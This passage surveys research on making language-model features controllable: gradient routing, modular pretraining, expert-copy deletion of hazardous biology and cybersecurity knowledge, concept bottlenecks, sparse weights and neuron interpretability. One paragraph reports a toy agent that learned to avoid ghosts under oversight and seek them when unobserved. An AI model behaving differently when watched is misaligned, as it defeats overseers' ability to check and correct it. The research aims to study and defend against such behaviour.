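Someone who adds a vector to an activation knows what they added but not which factors it changed. Ahuja and colleagues' theorem requires interventions on the factors themselves, which for a language model would mean, for example, rewriting a text to change only its sentiment. But a rewrite usually also changes word choice, length and emphasis. If these always change along with sentiment, no amount of such data will separate them, and researchers can't detect the problem from the activations alone.

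Successfully identifying features doesn't guarantee control over a model's behaviour. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives a two-variable example in which the data determine a causal model up to order and scale, yet the model does not validly describe the interventions that produced the data. In language models, the recovered factors are also properties of the text, and later layers may not use them in the form that a method finds.

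Reliable steering may not require complete identification, though. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that identifying groups of related concepts could be enough, whereas editing a single fact requires isolating individual concepts. Someone who wants to change a model's tone without affecting its accuracy has to separate tone from accuracy, but doesn't have to separate different tones from each other. They can test whether the separation works by scoring both tone and accuracy on many new prompts and measuring how much R varies.

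## Training a model so that its features can be controlled

Shih and colleagues found their register in models fine-tuned to write down each intermediate state, but they had to search for it after the fine-tuning. In other methods, the developer decides during training which part of the network will hold a capability or represent a concept, and can later turn that part up, down or off. Only some of the experiments measured whether everything else stayed the same.

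### Routing the learning signal

Gradient descent works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error on a training example, then adjusts all the weights together. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block some of these adjustments, depending on the example. They replace an activation a with

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no learning signal back. The two terms always add up to a, so the model's output doesn't depend on m. If m is 1, the example trains the weights that produced a. If m is 0, it doesn't train them through that activation.

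Suppose a model's prediction is w₁ + w₂, both weights start at 0, and the right answer for one kind of text is 1. Ordinary training raises both weights to 0.5, so deleting w₂ leaves half of what the model learned. If training on this text updates only w₂, then w₂ rises to 1 while w₁ stays at 0, and deleting w₂ removes everything the model learned from the text.

The labels don't have to cover every text. Once w₂ is close to 1, the error on an unlabelled text of the same kind is close to zero, so training on it barely changes w₁. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Filtering the training data lacks this protection, because any text that the filter misses trains the whole model.

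Cloud and colleagues' clearest demonstration of steering used a model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the learning signal through every entry of the residual stream except the first, in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a number to that entry made the model write about California. The tokens most closely aligned with the entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although only "California" had been routed there. Absorption therefore makes the entry control more than the token it was trained on. They illustrate the steering with sample completions, which don't show how much unrelated behaviour changed.

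They did measure side effects when they deleted a capability. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss, the average error in predicting the next token, by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The deletion damaged general ability slightly more than its target. The target was damaged more only after they trained the model for 32 steps on web text and briefly attempted to reteach the biology from two examples. The loss was then still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text.

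Gradient routing can also separate two courses of action. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid to reach either a diamond or a ghost, with one sub-network for each. When they could see which square the agent had reached, they trained only the matching sub-network. Afterwards they ran the diamond sub-network alone. With labels available 5% of the time, it did as well as the other methods with six times as many labels. An agent trained on rewards alone learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek nearby ones otherwise. This is a toy setting, and the approach needs the remaining sub-network to behave sensibly by itself.

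### Making the rest of the network tolerate the change

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) block updates to the weights directly, which reduces how much information leaks into the wrong part of the network. They also set the reserved part to zero whenever the model trains on text labelled as general, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.

They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. The method needed about 5 or 6% more computing power to reach the same loss on general subjects. After they deleted the reserved part, restoring the biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as many as for a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's internal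 representation of unwanted text, needed only 50. (Methods of that kind seem to leave a lot behind. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge, not remove it.)

Removing biology also made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental subjects. Its loss on these neighbouring subjects was higher than that of a model trained on everything except the biology articles, but lower than that of a model whose training excluded them too.

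In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model meant for Spanish, it performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage of Spanish into the rest of the model fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

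Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, come closest to an adjustable control. They add several small modules to each layer, one for each restricted subject, so that the layer computes

h′ = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h)

where E₁ is the main network, the other E's are the modules, and each m switches a module on or off. Text on a restricted subject always trains its own module and only sometimes trains the main network. On some batches of general text, the method switches on a random module as well, so that the main network learns to work with or without it.

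Their main model had 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The researchers measured performance by compute ratio, where 0.6 on a subject means that the model predicts text on it as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The modular model roughly matched separate models trained on filtered data, with a fifth of their combined training compute and at most 10% more active parameters in the layers with modules. When half of the training data had no labels, the modular model's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

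Roland and colleagues also turned one module's contribution up from 0 to 1 in small steps. The capability returned gradually to its normal level, and performance on general text didn't change. Switching on all the modules together left each capability as strong as before, whereas summing several LoRA adapters generally weakened the capabilities. The researchers measured the response matrix entries that link each module to general text and to the other subjects, and found them close to zero. But they measured loss, which could miss changes in tone or willingness to refuse. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it only once. They don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

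### Adding removable parts to a finished model

These methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapt the idea to three existing mixture-of-experts models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. In such a model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The method, REX, has four steps:

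1. In each layer, copy the eight experts that hazardous text uses most, relative to ordinary text, and weaken the originals.
2. Train further, so that hazardous text updates only the copies and ordinary text updates only the original experts. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies.
3. Delete the copies, and use a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.
4. For authorised users, put the copies back.

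The table shows each model's accuracy after the clean-up, with and without the copies. The hazard test has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. MMLU tests broad knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Model and subject | Hazard test | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 80.8 → 32.4 | 80.1 → 77.2 | 83.4 → 83.3 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 61.9 → 29.6 | 82.4 → 81.0 | 84.8 → 83.8 |
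| Gemma 4, biology | 71.0 → 33.6 | 72.6 → 68.7 | 69.1 → 66.0 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 46.5 → 28.2 | 81.4 → 80.7 | 84.4 → 83.2 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 52.8 → 26.3 | 84.4 → 84.1 | 84.0 → 83.9 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 38.9 → 29.4 | 72.5 → 71.9 | 63.1 → 53.6 |

The deletion is selective in most rows, but not in the last, where Gemma 4 lost 9.5 points in both mathematics and cybersecurity. Further ordinary training reduced the loss in mathematics to 2.2 points. For biology, ten biology and health subjects account for 57% to 75% of the fall in MMLU, though they make up only 15% of the questions.

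The table doesn't include the performance lost in the earlier steps. The original Qwen3.5 scored 82.4 on MMLU, so the public version without hazardous biology is 5.2 points worse than the original, not 2.9. The copies also didn't contain all of the hazardous knowledge. In Intern-S2, deleting them before the clean-up lowered the biology score only from 79.4 to 64.3. This was still a much larger drop than from deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts, which left the score at 78.9.

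Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions raised the biology score of Qwen3.5 treated with REX from 32.4 to 42.8, and that of a model treated with RMU alone from 44.1 to 78.3. However, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their model with the copies in place and deleted them afterwards. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies, so the result is much more relevant to a developer's own later training than to deliberate tampering.

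These modules all correspond to subjects, which are fairly easy to label. A module for sycophancy or caution would be harder to build, because these can appear in text on any subject and training data rarely come with labels for them.

### Passing predictions through named units

A routed module covers a whole subject and has no finer controls inside it. A concept-bottleneck model has a layer in which each unit stands for one named concept. The network processes the text, this layer computes how strongly each concept is present, and the model predicts the next token from these activations. If a final linear layer makes the prediction, concept k adds cₖwₖ to a token's score, where cₖ is the concept's activation and wₖ is its weight for that token. As with any vector added at the last layer, raising cₖ by 1 then changes the score by the same amount, wₖ, for every prompt.

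Changing one concept can still affect another. If "sport" and "business" both have large weights for "win", turning up "sport" also raises the score of a word typical of business. Once the model produces a word, that word becomes part of the input, and the model recomputes every concept from it. So the effect of turning up a concept is exactly linear for one token's score but not for a whole answer.

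*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the named units detected concepts with an accuracy less than one percentage point below that of a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for the purpose. The researchers also measured the quality of the text and whether setting a unit such as "sport" to a high value made the text about sport. None of these tests shows whether the other concepts stayed the same, so it is an assumption, based on the model's design, that each concept can be changed separately.

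The largest such model is Steerling, from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the design with more than 100,000 concepts, whose contributions are added together. The goal is millions of concepts. Earlier models were much smaller and had far fewer concepts.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B, which has 8.4 billion parameters and 33,732 medical concepts learned from labels. The researchers replaced the model's predicted concept values with their own. They also tried other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, a conventional model. They concluded that these methods could not correct the models' errors, even though the internal representations were nearly perfect. So named units, too, can be readable without being steerable. The study did not test separability.

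### Removing most of the connections

Training a weight-sparse transformer forces most of its weights to zero, so each unit connects to only a few others, but it does not give the model named parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI pruned each model to the smallest part, or circuit, that could still do each of a set of simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with a similar loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

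Smaller circuits should overlap less. In a network with 10,000 connections where each task uses 1,600 at random, two tasks will share about 256, or 16% of each circuit. If each task uses only 100, they will share about one. Real circuits aren't random, and related tasks probably share much more than this. The necessity test covers only the task that the circuit performs. Testing whether the circuit is separable would require deleting it and scoring the model on other tasks.

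Making a model's weights sparse reduces its capability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes sparse models as retaining some of their ability to model language. It finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. The work is still small in scale, and the pretrained dense model used for comparison has 70 million parameters. To connect sparse models with dense ones, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with linear maps called bridges that convert activations between them. They trained the sparse model and bridges so that any mixture of sparse and dense layers would predict text well. In principle, someone could plan a change in the sparse model, which is easier to interpret, and carry it over to the dense one.

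### Whether ordinary training already gives clean units

Special training would be less necessary if ordinary models already had units with one meaning each. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. This challenges the long-held assumption that ordinary models lack such units, which researchers made because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

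*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These numbers come from preliminary audits, and they depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures develop this way, as a neuron's response spreads from one meaning to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

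Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, an older image model, also suggests that a network's design affects how easily people can interpret its neurons. Originally, almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. Changes to the architecture, meant to help deep layers learn, raised the share to 99% or more with the same model size and training data.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe the method more fully in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model distinguished text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. But they also found neurons with several unrelated roles, and one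 for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Anthropic's figure is narrower, covering only what each neuron adds to the residual stream, not what activates it. Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words the vector promotes. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The neuron that promotes "John" for both the Gospel and the password-cracking tool does not count as such a case, because it adds the same word each time.

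### Why one meaning is not separate control

A neuron with one meaning does not necessarily control only one behaviour. At least two behaviours depend on the "John" neuron, so turning it down to weaken the model's knowledge of password cracking would also make the model less likely to name the right author of the Gospel.

Many neurons can also serve one behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%, the rise Tigges and colleagues saw when they kept only the strongest 7.8% of expert neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but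 the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear meaning, turning one up or down changes only a tiny part of what the model is doing.

Later layers can also link behaviours that separate neurons control. Suppose one neuron adds only formality and another adds only length, but a later layer makes formal answers longer. Turning down the length neuron can cancel this side effect but, as with the response matrix, fixed settings work only if the side effect is the same size on every prompt. Shone and Dunlap showed that steering with single neurons can match trained methods, but that comparison concerns the intended behaviour rather than side effects.

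None of the figures for clean neurons comes from turning up one neuron on many prompts and scoring the effect on the model's other behaviour. Roland and colleagues ran a similar test on their modules, which did well because the main network had been trained to predict general text with modules switched on and off. Their success has little to do with single meanings, since each module contains many neurons, which may be as mixed as any others.
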